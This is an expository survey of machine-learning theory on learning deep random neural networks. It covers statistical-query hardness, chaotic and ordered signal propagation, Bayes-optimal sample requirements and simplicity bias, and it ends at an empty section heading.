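In *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models*, Daniely (2026) proposes a richer family of models. Each example comes with many labels, and each label is a simple function either of the input or of simpler labels. A photograph of a car, for instance, might have labels for dark regions and curves, then for wheels and windows, and finally for the car. Daniely proves that residual networks, in which each layer adds its output to its input, can learn all the labels in polynomial time when trained layer by layer. Training does not require knowing which labels are simpler, and the theorem holds for every input distribution. Some models in this family need depth that grows polynomially with the number of inputs.

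Random weights also appear in this work, but they help the learner. In a simplified model of a human teacher, a circuit computes the answer in many small steps, and each extra label is a majority vote over randomly chosen steps, some with their signs reversed. With enough of these labels, the required hierarchy exists with high probability. The learner can succeed even if the circuit computes a cryptographic function that is likely to be impossible to learn from its final output alone, because the random votes reveal enough about the intermediate steps.

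## What happens as random target networks get deeper?

A polynomial-time approximation scheme exists for random targets of any constant depth, but *Most Neural Networks Are Almost Learnable* leaves open what happens when the depth grows with the number of inputs. In the theorems below, the inputs are random bits that don't depend on the target's weights. *On the Learnability of Deep Random Networks* (Das, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2019) proved that statistical query algorithms cannot efficiently learn random networks of sign neurons once the depth grows faster than the logarithm of the number of inputs.

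The paper's target networks have n inputs of +1 or −1, several hidden layers of n sign neurons without biases, and one sign neuron as output. One passage describes the weights as uniform between 0 and 1, but the proofs use Gaussian weights, and the result depends on this choice. If all the weights were positive, most neurons would just compute whether the majority of their inputs were positive.

### How each layer separates two inputs

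The cosine c of the angle between two inputs measures how similar they are. For inputs made of ±1 bits, c is the proportion of positions where they agree minus the proportion where they differ.

Consider one neuron with a Gaussian weight vector w, and two inputs x and y at an angle θ. Only the part of w in the plane containing x and y affects the neuron's responses to them, and the direction of that part is uniformly random. The neuron therefore gives the two inputs different signs with probability θ/π. The product of its two responses is −1 in that case and +1 otherwise, so it averages

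1 − 2θ/π = (2/π) arcsin c.

The cosine between the two inputs after the layer is the average of this product over the n neurons, so it has the same expected value. If the cosine starts at 0.9, it falls to about 0.71, 0.51, 0.34, 0.22, 0.14 and 0.09 after successive layers. When c is small, arcsin c is close to c, so each further layer multiplies the cosine by about 2/π, or 0.64.

Almost identical inputs separate even faster at first. Two inputs of 1,000 bits that differ in one position have a cosine of 0.998, and four successive layers reduce it to 0.96, 0.82, 0.61 and 0.42. If the cosine is 1 − ε for a small ε, one layer reduces it to about 1 − 0.9√ε. Repeated square roots quickly bring any small positive number close to 1, so the number of layers needed to separate the most similar inputs grows only like log log n.

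In a real network, the cosine does not shrink all the way to zero because it is an average over n random neurons. At each layer it differs from its expected value by about 1/√n, or 0.03 for 1,000 neurons. Das and colleagues proved that the positive and negative deviations nearly cancel, so the cosine averaged over all random networks keeps shrinking exponentially with depth. But there is a tiny chance that some layer maps two inputs to the same vector, and no later layer could then separate them. The bound therefore keeps improving only while the depth is well below √n.

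### From right angles to a lower bound

Let f be the target, and let g be any function with values between −1 and 1, chosen without knowledge of the weights. The correlation between them is the average of g(x)f(x) over the inputs. Squaring it gives an average over pairs of inputs,

E[g(x)g(y)f(x)f(y)].

The next step is to average over the random weights too. If x and y are the same input, f(x)f(y) is 1, but such pairs are exponentially rare. For all other pairs, f(x)f(y) averages almost zero, because the two inputs are nearly at right angles by the time they reach the output neuron. The average squared correlation therefore shrinks exponentially with depth. The proof uses only one input from each opposite pair, or half of the 2ⁿ inputs, because a sign network without biases always gives opposite inputs opposite labels. The labels on one half therefore determine the labels on the other.

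When labels are ±1 and the learner knows the input distribution, correlational queries are as powerful as any other statistical queries. Any query φ(x, y) equals (φ(x, 1) + φ(x, −1))/2 + y(φ(x, 1) − φ(x, −1))/2. The first term doesn't depend on the label, so the learner can compute its average without a query, and a correlational query gives the average of the second.

Suppose that the answer to every correlational query is zero. For most deep random networks, this is within the tolerance. The learner then asks the same questions and returns the same predictor whichever of these networks it faces, and no single predictor correlates noticeably with most of them. If a learner makes p queries with tolerance 1/r and its predictor has a correlation of 1/q with the target, then for depth L

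p × max(r, q)² must be at least e^(bL),

where b is a positive constant. The recurrence suggests a bound of about (π/2)^L, which is roughly 8,000 at depth 20 and 4 × 10¹⁹ at depth 100. At a depth of C log n it is n^(0.45C), which is still polynomial in n, but it exceeds every polynomial once the depth grows faster than log n.

A linear predictor comes close to this limit. Das and colleagues compare the target with a linear network that has the same weights but no sign functions. The correlation between a standard Gaussian number t and its sign is the average of |t|, which is √(2/π), or about 0.8. Each layer multiplies the correlation between the two networks by this factor, so the correlation is about 0.32 at depth 5, 0.10 at depth 10 and 0.01 at depth 20. The learner can find the best linear predictor without knowing the weights, by asking for the correlation between the label and each input.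 The squared correlation shrinks by a factor of 2/π per layer, the same rate as in the recurrence.

Depth alone does not make a target hard to learn. Layer-by-layer training can learn the deep targets of Ren and colleagues because some products of two inputs correlate with the label, and training can start from those. In a deep random sign network, even the first hidden layer's outputs are almost uncorrelated with the label, so training has no comparable starting point.

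### Ordered and chaotic networks

Sign neurons push inputs apart, but other activations can pull them together. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues worked out when each happens in very wide random networks in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016). They draw the weights into a layer with N inputs from a Gaussian of variance σ_w²/N and the biases from one of variance σ_b². As a signal passes through the layers, the mean square of the neurons' weighted sums usually settles at some value q. In their simulations of tanh networks with 1,000 neurons per layer, the mean square often settled in only four layers, while the cosines between inputs took about 20.

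Two identical inputs stay identical, so a cosine of 1 never changes. What matters is whether a slightly smaller cosine moves towards 1 or away from it. If the cosine is 1 − ε, the next layer changes ε to about χε, where

χ = σ_w² E[φ′(√q z)²].

Here φ′ is the slope of the activation and z is a standard Gaussian variable. Similar inputs converge when χ is below 1 (the ordered phase) and separate when χ is above 1 (the chaotic phase). The boundary at χ = 1 is called the "edge of chaos". For sign neurons, χ is infinite because the activation jumps at zero, so a small gap grows to its square root instead of growing by a fixed factor.

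ReLU networks without biases lie on the boundary when their weights are scaled to keep the signal at a steady size. Different inputs still converge, but slowly. Two perpendicular inputs have a cosine of 0.32 after one layer, 0.87 after ten and 0.996 after a hundred. ReLU outputs are never negative, so any two lists of them share a large positive part, which grows with depth. *Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (2023) describes the network as approaching a random constant function.

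A nearly constant function is easy to learn. If the label is the sign of the output of a 100-layer ReLU network, two perpendicular inputs get different labels in only about 2.8 per cent of random networks. A learner that always predicts the more common label is therefore right at least 97 per cent of the time on average. The network's small departures from a constant may be complicated, but they contribute little to the error.

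Deep tanh networks can be easy to learn for a different reason. With standard Xavier weights and no biases, each layer shrinks the signal, and tanh is almost linear near zero, so later layers add less and less nonlinearity. In the limit of wide layers, the linear part accounts for more than 80 per cent of the output's mean square at any depth. Unlike the sign networks, these networks therefore stay correlated with linear functions as they get deeper.

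### Restoring the hardness by normalising

Das and colleagues conjectured that random ReLU networks with each layer's outputs normalised to mean 0 and variance 1 are also hard to learn. They proved that the expected cosine cannot grow from one layer to the next, but could not control its random fluctuations over many layers. In *A Deep Conditioning Treatment of Neural Networks*, Agarwal, Awasthi and Kale (2020) proved hardness with this normalisation for a broad family of activations, including ReLU and tanh.

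Their argument uses the activation's Hermite components. Normalising removes the constant component, and the shares of degrees 1, 2, 3 and so on then add up to 1. If these shares are s₁, s₂, s₃, …, one wide layer changes the cosine from c to

s₁c + s₂c² + s₃c³ + …

When c is small, its higher powers hardly matter, so each layer multiplies the cosine by about s₁, the linear share. s₁ is 0.64 for the sign function and 0.73 for normalised ReLU. The table shows how the cosine between two inputs changes through very wide layers, starting from 0.5.

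| Layers | Sign | Normalised ReLU | Ordinary ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.006 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.00006 | 0.002 | 0.95 |

Subtracting the mean thus moves ReLU networks from the edge of chaos into the chaotic phase, where χ is about 1.47.

Agarwal and colleagues also strengthened the conclusion. They point out that the 2019 theorem establishes hardness for a class that contains most random networks, which does not rule out a learner that succeeds on most members of the class. They prove that any learner with polynomially fine tolerance needs a number of queries exponential in the depth even to achieve a polynomially small correlation on half of the random draws.

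However, the theorem's proof requires wide layers, with a width of order L/(μ²δ²), where μ is the nonlinear share of the activation and 1 − δ is the largest cosine between two inputs. For inputs of 100 random bits, 50 layers and normalised ReLU, this is about 1.8 million neurons per layer, ignoring constant factors. The 2019 theorem for sign networks requires only as many neurons per layer as there are inputs.

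### When the random network is the learner's starting point

Separating inputs can help when the random weights are in the network being trained, for example when only the output layer of a deep random network is trainable. Agarwal and colleagues proved that with normalised activations and enough depth, the features of different training examples become almost perpendicular, even if the examples are very similar. Gradient descent can then fit each label with little effect on the others, and it reaches a training error of ε in a number of steps proportional to only log(1/ε).

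But if the features of all inputs are nearly perpendicular, the training examples are little help in predicting the output for a new input. Agarwal and colleagues bound the error on new inputs only relative to the best linear predictor on the same features. The bound is useful only if the squared size of that predictor's weights is small compared with the number of examples. Their CIFAR-10 experiments used a version of ReLU whose nonlinear share is 1.6 per cent. With this version, 32 random layers reduce a small cosine by only about 40 per cent, so the network still preserves much of the similarity between images at the start of training.

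Training all the layers works best when the network starts near the edge of chaos. In *Deep Information Propagation*, Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016) found that the cosine between two inputs approaches its final value exponentially, over a characteristic number of layers. In the ordered phase this number is −1/log χ, or about 9 layers when χ is 0.9 and about 100 when it is 0.99. In their experiments on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 images, networks were trainable only if their depth was not much larger than this number. Each layer also multiplies the mean square of the gradient by χ as it passes backwards through the network. When χ is 0.9, only about 0.5 per cent of the mean square remains after 50 layers, while in the chaotic phase it grows exponentially.

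*Criticality versus uniformity in deep neural networks* (2023) concludes that starting at the edge of chaos is necessary for the best trainability but not sufficient, because weights there can still be large enough to saturate the tanh neurons. *Network Degeneracy as an Indicator of Training Performance* (2023) reports that ReLU networks that make all inputs look alike before training tend to perform worse and less consistently after it. These theories mostly describe very wide layers, and *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* (2026) studies how the edge of chaos moves in narrower ones.

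### Training networks to imitate deep random ones

Das and colleagues also tested whether ordinary training can learn deep random targets. Their target networks had 512 inputs, drawn uniformly between −0.5 and 0.5, and 50 neurons per hidden layer. The depth ranged from 2 to 20, and the activation was sign, ReLU or sigmoid. They normalised each layer's outputs because the deeper targets would otherwise have been close to constant. The label was the sign of the final output.

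Each learner was trained on 10 million labelled examples, more than 100 for every weight in the deepest target. It had the same architecture as the target or a somewhat larger one, with up to two more layers or up to twice the width. It used the same activation function as the target, except that ReLU replaced the sign function, which has no useful gradient. Das and colleagues tuned the training settings and used dropout, batch normalisation and skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it.

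They measured success by the AUC, the probability that the learner gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. The AUC is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing. For all three activations, the AUC on new examples was close to 1 for shallow targets and fell to about 0.5 as the depth increased. Making the learner larger than the target did not significantly improve the results.

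The statistical-query lower bound does not by itself explain these failures. With 10 million examples, a learner can estimate a correlation to within about 0.0003. If one takes the bound as (π/2)^L, it rules out success at that tolerance only from a depth of about 36, even for a learner that makes only one query. The results fit the linear calculation better. For sign targets, the best linear predictor should have an AUC of around 0.56 at depth 10 and 0.51 at depth 20, so the learners may have found little beyond the linear part of the deepest targets.

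The results for sigmoid targets are harder to explain. The AUC was still 0.95 at depth 11 but dropped abruptly to 0.5 for deeper targets, and Das and colleagues left the reason open. If a neuron's weighted sum has variance 1, the sigmoid is about 98 per cent linear after normalisation, so a linear predictor should do well even at depth 20. If the weights are much larger, the sigmoid acts like a step, and the AUC should fall gradually, as it does for sign targets. A sudden drop fits neither case and could reflect a failure of training. Training the same deep learners on an easy target would help to show whether this was the cause, but the paper reports no such test.

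The experiment shows that the training methods of 2019 failed on these targets, at one width and one number of inputs. It doesn't establish that current methods would fail at the same depths.

### Are deep random networks cryptographically hard?

A lower bound for statistical queries does not rule out every efficient algorithm. Parities, for example, are hard to learn with statistical queries but can be learned efficiently from examples with noiseless labels. The labels of a random network are also noiseless, so a method that examines individual examples might find structure that does not appear in averages.

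Cryptographic hardness would require something like a pseudorandom function, which is a family of functions, each determined by a secret key, that no efficient algorithm can tell apart from a completely random function, even if it chooses the inputs and sees the outputs. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* explains that a class containing such a family is hard for every efficient learner, because a learner that could predict new outputs could also tell the function apart from a random one.

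Das and colleagues asked whether deep random networks are cryptographic hash functions and gave some evidence that they might be. For k inputs, no two of them equal or opposite, the cosines between their representations are typically about 1/√n, ignoring logarithms, after a number of layers proportional to log n. The output neuron's k weighted sums are then almost independent, and so are their signs, which are the labels. They proved that the joint distribution of the k labels differs from that of k fair coin flips by at most about k²/√n, again ignoring logarithms.

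This is weak evidence, because the bound is informative only when k is well below n^(1/4), which is about 32 for a million inputs, and a learner would normally see far more examples than that. More layers do not improve the bound, since each layer adds new deviations of about 1/√n to the cosines. Even much stronger independence would not be enough to show that the networks are hard to learn. A random parity on n bits gives independent fair labels to up to n suitably chosen inputs, but is still easy to learn.

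Some random networks are not pseudorandom. If the depth is proportional to log n, a linear predictor beats guessing by an amount that shrinks no faster than a power of 1/n, which an efficient test can detect. At any depth, a sign network without biases gives opposite inputs opposite labels, and an algorithm that chooses the inputs can check for this. Such a network could therefore be pseudorandom only on a set of inputs that contains no opposite pairs.

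Networks with specially constructed weights can be cryptographically hard to learn at much smaller depths. *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (2022) proves that constant-depth ReLU networks are hard to learn under Gaussian inputs, even if the learner can query the label of any input. Depth 6 is enough under the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption, which underlies some widely used encryption. These networks compute a pseudorandom function whose secret key is part of the weights. Das and colleagues left open whether independent Gaussian weights can produce comparable hardness when the depth grows faster than log n.

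## How much data does a random target network require, and can known algorithms use it?

A target can be hard to learn because the examples contain too little information, or because no fast algorithm can learn it from them. The hardness theorems concern the second difficulty. To study the first separately, theorists ask how well a learner with unlimited computing time could do. In the results below, the target has random weights. Unless stated otherwise, the inputs are Gaussian, so their distribution is not tailored to those weights.

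### The best possible learner

The Bayes-optimal learner is given the target's architecture, the distribution of its weights and the amount of noise in the labels. It uses the examples to compute the posterior distribution, which is the probability of each setting of the weights given those examples. For a new input, it averages the outputs of all settings, weighted by their posterior probabilities.

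Suppose the examples leave only two possible targets, equally probable, with outputs of 1 and 3 for some new input. Predicting the mean, 2, gives a squared error of 1 either way, and any other prediction p has an expected squared error of 1 + (p − 2)². The mean minimizes expected squared error for any posterior distribution, so no algorithm has a lower average squared error over random targets and datasets than one that predicts the posterior mean. An algorithm can do better on a particular target, for instance by starting from a lucky guess.

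Averaging over all possible weights is usually impractical. Drawing one setting of the weights from the posterior and using its output takes less computation. In the example, this means answering 1 or 3 at random, so the squared error is 0 or 4 and averages 2, twice the optimum. The factor of two holds in general, and averaging the outputs of s independent draws gives 1 + 1/s times the optimal error.

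### From d examples to d²

Cui, Krzakala and Zdeborová (2023), in *Bayes-optimal Learning of Deep Random Networks of Extensive-width*, studied deep random targets whose widths are proportional to the number of inputs d. When the number of examples n is also proportional to d, only the linear part of the target is learnable, and well-tuned ridge regression is optimal. When n grows faster than d, they found that ridge regression and kernel methods are no longer optimal, while networks trained by gradient descent learn the target almost perfectly.

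A target with d inputs and one layer of m hidden neurons has md hidden weights. If m is proportional to d, learning them should take on the order of d² examples. *Bayes-optimal learning of an extensive-width neural network from quadratically many samples* (Maillard et al., 2024) calculates the optimal error at this scale for the activation z². Such a network's outputs depend on its weights only through a d × d matrix, and many sets of neurons give the same matrix. With Gaussian weights, a learner can therefore estimate the matrix but not identify the individual neurons.

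Barbier, Camilli and colleagues extended the calculation to other activations in three papers from 2025: *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation*, *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* and *Statistical physics of deep learning*. They found that with most activations, the optimal learner does identify individual neurons once it has enough examples.

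### The universal and specialisation phases

Suppose a target has 200 inputs and 100 hidden neurons, and a learner has 100,000 examples. The linear part of the target has only 200 coefficients, so the learner can estimate it almost exactly. The quadratic part has about 20,000 coefficients, which the learner can estimate fairly well. But the cubic part has about 1.35 million, far more than the number of examples. The learner can predict the cubic and higher parts only by finding the 20,000 hidden weights that generate them.

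With too few examples, even the optimal learner cannot do this. It fits only the linear and quadratic parts of the target, and the rest acts as noise. Barbier and colleagues call this regime the universal phase, because Gaussian weights and random ±1 weights give the same error. For ReLU targets, the error falls slowly as the estimate of the quadratic part improves. The activation tanh(2z) has no quadratic part, so the error stays at about 16 per cent of the output's mean square.

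In the specialisation phase, the learner's neurons line up with individual neurons of the target. All the higher-degree parts of the target function then become partly predictable at the same time, and the error falls faster.

For activations without a quadratic part, one can work out where the transition occurs from a fairly simple formula. Let q be the cosine between a learner's weight vector and the matching one in the target, and let Δ be the variance of the label noise. Define g(q) = s₃q³ + s₄q⁴ + …, where sₖ is the mean square of the activation's degree-k part. With Gaussian hidden weights and equal output weights, the aligned solution becomes the more probable one when, for some q,

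n ln[(Δ + g(1))/(Δ + g(1) − g(q))] > md[−q − ln(1 − q)].

The left side measures how much better the aligned solution fits the examples. The right side is a penalty that reflects how few weight settings are so close to the target's. For tanh(2z) and a noise variance of 0.1, the gain first matches the penalty at q = 0.83 as the number of examples grows. The gain there is 0.27 per example and the penalty is 0.94 per weight, so the learner needs about 3.5 examples per hidden weight, or 70,000 for the network with 200 inputs and 100 neurons. At that point the optimal error drops by almost half.

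The table gives the transition for several targets with half as many hidden neurons as inputs. The output weights in the second row take the values ±1.34 and ±0.45 equally often.

| Activation | Hidden weights | Output weights | Noise variance | Transition at n/d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh(2z) | Gaussian | Equal | 0.1 | 1.8 |
| tanh(2z) | Gaussian | Four values | 0.1 | 1.0 for the larger, about 5 for the smaller |
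| (z³ − 3z)/√6 | Gaussian | Equal | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| (z³ − 3z)/√6 | ±1 | Equal | 1.25 | 1.1 |
| ReLU | Gaussian | Equal | 0.1 | 5.5 |

The transition comes earlier for hidden weights of ±1 because the learner has only two values to choose from for each weight. The ReLU figure comes from a simplified formula in the January 2025 paper and is probably too high, since *Statistical physics of deep learning* reports that this formula predicts a later transition than experiments show.

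### Strong neurons and shallow layers come first

A neuron with a larger output weight has more influence on the labels, so the learner can identify it from fewer examples. Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, worked out the consequences when the output weights decrease as a power law, with the ith largest proportional to 1/i^β. For activations with no quadratic part, neuron i becomes learnable when

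n aᵢ²/(d(Δ + ε))

exceeds a threshold that depends on the activation. Here aᵢ is the neuron's output weight and ε is the learner's current error, which acts as extra noise. As n grows, the neurons cross the threshold one after another.

If β is above 1/2, the number of learnable neurons grows like (n/d)^(1/(2β)), and the total error is proportional to this number times d/n. With β = 1, the error falls like 1/√n until around m²d examples, when all m neurons are learnable. After that, it falls like 1/n. The optimal learner ignores neurons it cannot identify, but a trained network may use its spare neurons to fit noise. Nguyen and Barbier trained networks on 40,000 examples from a target with 200 inputs and 100 hidden neurons. A network with fewer hidden neurons than the target had a lower test error than one with the same number as the target.

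In deeper targets, learning proceeds from the input towards the output. Barbier and colleagues considered targets with two hidden layers, each half as wide as the input, with a scaled tanh activation and a noise variance of 0.2. When the output weights are Gaussian, the optimal learner starts to identify the first layer's weights early, but the second layer's only when n/d² reaches about 2.8. In their formulas, the second layer's weights cannot align unless the first layer's do. However, the learner can partly recover the product of the two weight matrices without knowing either one.

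For three or more hidden layers, the calculation was simplified by removing the linear and quadratic parts of the activation. All the layers then start to align at the same number of examples, but the deeper layers align less accurately. The number of examples needed per layer also rises with depth. Deeper random targets therefore require more information, in addition to the computational difficulty that the statistical-query bounds describe.

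### Which steps are proved

Most of these results come from statistical physics and are not theorems. The main tool is the replica method, which finds the average of a logarithm by calculating averages for a whole number of copies of the system and then letting that number go to zero. This step has no general justification, although mathematicians have since proved many of the method's predictions for simpler models. Barbier and colleagues also assume that the outputs of networks drawn from the posterior are jointly Gaussian. Their tests with 300 inputs agree closely with this assumption.

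Proofs now exist for the reduction to a linear model when n is proportional to d, and for the optimal error with the activation z² and Gaussian weights. Barbier and colleagues conjecture that their formula is exact for one hidden layer and an activation without a quadratic part, and they give a partial proof of this. Nguyen and Barbier derived the same formula without the replica method, by removing one neuron at a time, but their argument is also heuristic.

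The formula is less certain when the activation has a quadratic part, as ReLU does. For the activation z² with Gaussian weights and a narrow hidden layer, it seems to predict that the learner can identify individual neurons, which is impossible. Barbier and colleagues could not rule out numerical error as the cause, because the quantity they maximise differs by at most about 1 per cent between the right and wrong solutions.

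Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a method that draws weights from the posterior by simulating the motion of a particle, produces errors that closely match the predictions for the specialisation phase when it starts at the target's own weights. This confirms the error of the aligned solution, but does not show that a learner could find that solution or exactly where it becomes the more probable one. The theory also works for some realistic inputs. When shrunken images of handwritten digits were labelled by random targets, the optimal error was close to the prediction for Gaussian inputs with the same correlations, except when there were few examples.

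### What practical algorithms achieve

From a random start, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo quickly reaches the error of the universal phase and then stops improving, even when there are enough examples for the aligned solution to have a lower error. Barbier and colleagues found that with equal or few-valued output weights, the time to leave this plateau grows exponentially with the number of inputs. At 150 inputs, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo still found the aligned solution for tanh targets with equal output weights, but not for the corresponding ReLU targets. For hidden weights of ±1, they used a different Monte Carlo method and found the aligned solution only when they started close to the target.

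Adam, a widely used form of gradient descent, behaves similarly. On ReLU targets with equal output weights, its error levels off at twice that of the universal phase, as does the error of a single draw from the posterior. Widening the learner helps to a limited extent. When the target had 100 hidden neurons, a learner with 500 reached 1.2 times the universal error, matching an average of five draws. On tanh targets, Adam levels off close to the universal error itself, so it has learned little beyond the linear part.

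Barbier and colleagues also adapted an algorithm by Maillard and colleagues that estimates the target's quadratic part directly. It runs in polynomial time and reaches the universal error for any number of examples, but by design it cannot identify individual neurons.

Random-features ridge regression did worse than the optimal learner, even with far more neurons than the target. For a target with 150 inputs and 75 hidden neurons, Barbier and colleagues used 33,750 random neurons, about three for every weight in the target, and tuned the ridge penalty by cross-validation. Random features cannot align with the target's neurons, so the regression's error cannot fall as the optimal learner's does after the transition.

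With two hidden layers and equal output weights, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo learned the first layer but went on to learn the second only in a small network with 50 inputs. Adam aligned neither layer with the target, and its error leveled off at the higher value of the universal phase. Barbier and colleagues do not know why Adam does worse.

### How strong is the evidence for a gap?

The evidence of computational hardness is fairly strong when the output weights are all equal or take only a few values. Several quite different algorithms stop improving at errors that the theory predicts, and the plateaus lengthen rapidly as the networks grow. Barbier and colleagues conjecture that for such targets with one hidden layer, no polynomial-time algorithm can beat the universal error given on the order of d² examples.

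The cubic activation has another reason to show a gap. If the other neurons' contributions act as noise, finding one neuron is equivalent to tensor PCA, the problem of finding a direction hidden in a noisy three-index table. Known efficient algorithms for tensor PCA need a much stronger signal than a learner with unlimited computation does. Thresholding the labels makes the direction easy to find when the target has just one cubic neuron, but it helps less when many neurons contribute equally to each label, because a large label is then only weak evidence about any one of them.

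The case is much weaker for ordinary random networks, whose output weights are also Gaussian. Tests on these targets were inconclusive. *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* reports that half of Adam's error was below the universal error when there were many examples. Both the halving and the choice to stop training when the test error was lowest favour Adam in this comparison. With power-law output weights, Nguyen and Barbier found that Adam's error fell at close to the optimal rate, although Adam did not learn the neurons with the smallest output weights, about 5 per cent of the total. They could not tell whether a computational barrier or their training settings caused this. Unequal output weights may help because training can find the strongest neurons first, which reduces the noise that hides the others.

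Any gap also depends on the number of examples. The tensor method of Awasthi and colleagues identifies the neurons in polynomial time, but with 200 inputs and 100 neurons its proof requires about 10¹⁵ examples to estimate the four-index table to within 0.1. The optimal learner needs only a few hundred thousand to begin identifying neurons. Nobody has established how many examples an efficient algorithm needs between these two figures.

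## Do random networks compute simple functions, and does that explain generalisation?

Trained networks often have far more weights than training examples, so many settings of the weights fit every training label. Some of these settings predict new labels badly, yet training usually finds one that predicts well. Researchers disagree about how much of this success is due to gradient descent. An alternative explanation is that networks with random weights tend to compute simple functions, so most networks that fit the data would generalise well, however they were found. In this section the random weights belong to the learner, and the inputs are bit strings, images or draws from any fixed distribution, not tailored to those weights.

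### Wide random networks as Gaussian processes

Suppose we draw Gaussian weights and biases as Poole and colleagues did, with variances σ_w²/N and σ_b² for a layer with N inputs. For two inputs x and x′ with d entries each, the two weighted sums of a neuron in the first hidden layer are jointly Gaussian with covariance

K₁(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w²(x·x′)/d.

A neuron in the second layer adds up the outputs of all the first-layer neurons, each multiplied by its own independent weight. If the first layer is very wide, the central limit theorem makes this sum Gaussian as well. Repeating the argument gives the covariance in layer l + 1 from the one in layer l:

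Kₗ₊₁(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² E[φ(u)φ(v)].

Here φ is the activation, u and v are Gaussian variables with mean 0, and Kₗ gives their variances and covariance. The output of a very wide random network is therefore a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any finite list of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Radford Neal studied networks with one hidden layer in 1996. *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (2017) extends the argument to deeper networks by making the layers infinitely wide one after another, while *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (2018) lets all the widths grow together.

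This limit can be used to calculate how often a random network gives similar inputs the same label. If two strings of 100 bits differ in one place, a wide random ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases gives them the same label 94 per cent of the time. A function drawn uniformly from all possible yes-or-no functions would do so 50 per cent of the time.

### Which functions come up most often

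Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, counted the functions that small random networks compute. Their networks had seven input bits, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons and a yes-or-no output. Seven bits have 128 settings, so there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) possible functions. If these were equally likely, even ten billion random networks would almost certainly all compute different functions.

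Some functions appeared repeatedly. The r-th most common function had a probability of about 1/(89r), so the most common one accounted for around 1 per cent of the networks. If this rule holds for all 2¹²⁸ functions, their probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. The largest sample had ten billion networks, enough to test the rule over only about the first ten of those orders of magnitude.

The common functions were all simple, in the sense that a standard compression algorithm could greatly shorten the list of each one's 128 outputs. But the same rule, if it holds throughout, gives about half the total probability to functions outside the 10¹⁹ most common. Random networks are far more likely than a uniform draw to produce a simple function, but they don't always do so.

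Valle Pérez and colleagues relate their findings to a general bound from information theory. If a simple procedure turns random inputs into outputs, an output with complexity K has a probability of at most 2^(−aK + b), where a and b depend on the procedure. The bound shows that any output with a high probability must be simple, but it does not prove that random networks are biased.

### How many bits must change

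De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018), in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, proved a different kind of simplicity for very wide random ReLU networks with n input bits. Starting from any input, the nearest one with a different label is on average at least about

√(n/(2π ln n))

bit flips away. With 10,000 bits, this is about 13. For a uniformly random function, one flip is almost always enough. If the bits are flipped in random order, the number needed to change the label grows in proportion to n, and simulations put it at about n/3. A uniformly random function needs only two random flips on average.

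A rough calculation explains both results. If the network is scaled so that its output is typically about 1 in size, flipping one bit changes the output by a Gaussian amount with variance at most about 4/n. If successive changes are roughly independent, it takes about n/4 random flips to change the output by 1. Choosing the flips carefully takes fewer, because there are many strings to choose from. Among all strings h flips away, the largest change is about 2h√(ln n/n), which reaches 1 when h is about half of √(n/ln n).

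A function can be simple to describe but sensitive to small changes in its input. A short program can compute the parity of all n bits, but flipping any one bit changes the parity, so wide random networks practically never compute it. The theorem's constant also depends on the activation function. For tanh networks in the chaotic phase, the distance from an input to the nearest input with a different label can shrink exponentially with depth.

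### Does gradient descent behave like random sampling?

The results so far describe networks before training. To apply them to trained networks, Valle Pérez and colleagues assume that gradient descent picks almost uniformly from the weight settings that fit the training data.

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested this assumption on handwritten digits. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons to distinguish even digits from odd ones, using 10,000 images. They repeated this a million times from different random starts and recorded how each trained network labelled the same 100 test images. For comparison, they needed random networks that also fitted the training labels. Drawing random weights until a network matched all 10,000 labels would have taken far too long, so they used the Gaussian-process limit to draw a million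 samples.

There are about 10³⁰ ways to label 100 images, but 913 of them accounted for 97.7 per cent of the trained networks and 99.96 per cent of the random samples. The average test error was 1.88 per cent for the trained networks and 1.61 per cent for the random ones. On a small dataset of radar measurements, training did slightly better than sampling, with an error of 4.59 per cent compared with 5.41 per cent.

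The agreement is less surprising than the number of possible labellings suggests. Most of the test images are easy, and Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different images were roughly independent. How often each labelling occurs therefore depends mainly on how hard each image is, which is largely the same for both methods. The Gaussian process has fixed features, so the experiment shows that this task needs little feature learning. The experiment cannot explain success on tasks where trained features do much better than fixed ones.

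For very small datasets, one can draw the weights at random until a network fits the labels, a method called "guess and check". Chiang, Ni and colleagues (*Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, 2023) found that this gave about the same test accuracy as gradient descent. They proposed the *volume hypothesis*, which holds that among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well occupy far more volume than those that do not.

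Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced this result to how Chiang and colleagues had initialised gradient descent. On a task with 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, guess and check reached 82.8 per cent accuracy. Gradient descent reached 83.6 per cent with the original initialisation and 96.3 per cent with a standard one. The original weights were so large that the loss and its gradient became tiny as soon as the network fitted the labels, and training practically stopped. The scale of the weights does not affect guess and check, because multiplying a ReLU layer by a positive constant does not change the predicted labels.

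Peleg and Hein also started gradient descent from networks that guess and check had found. Although these networks already fitted every training label, further training almost always improved test accuracy. Widening the networks helped gradient descent but not guess and check. Adding layers made guess and check worse and did not help gradient descent.

These experiments are limited to tiny training sets because random guesses rarely fit larger ones. If each label were guessed by a coin flip, all the labels would be right on average once in 65,536 tries for 16 images and once in about four billion tries for 32.

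### When a narrow network could label the data

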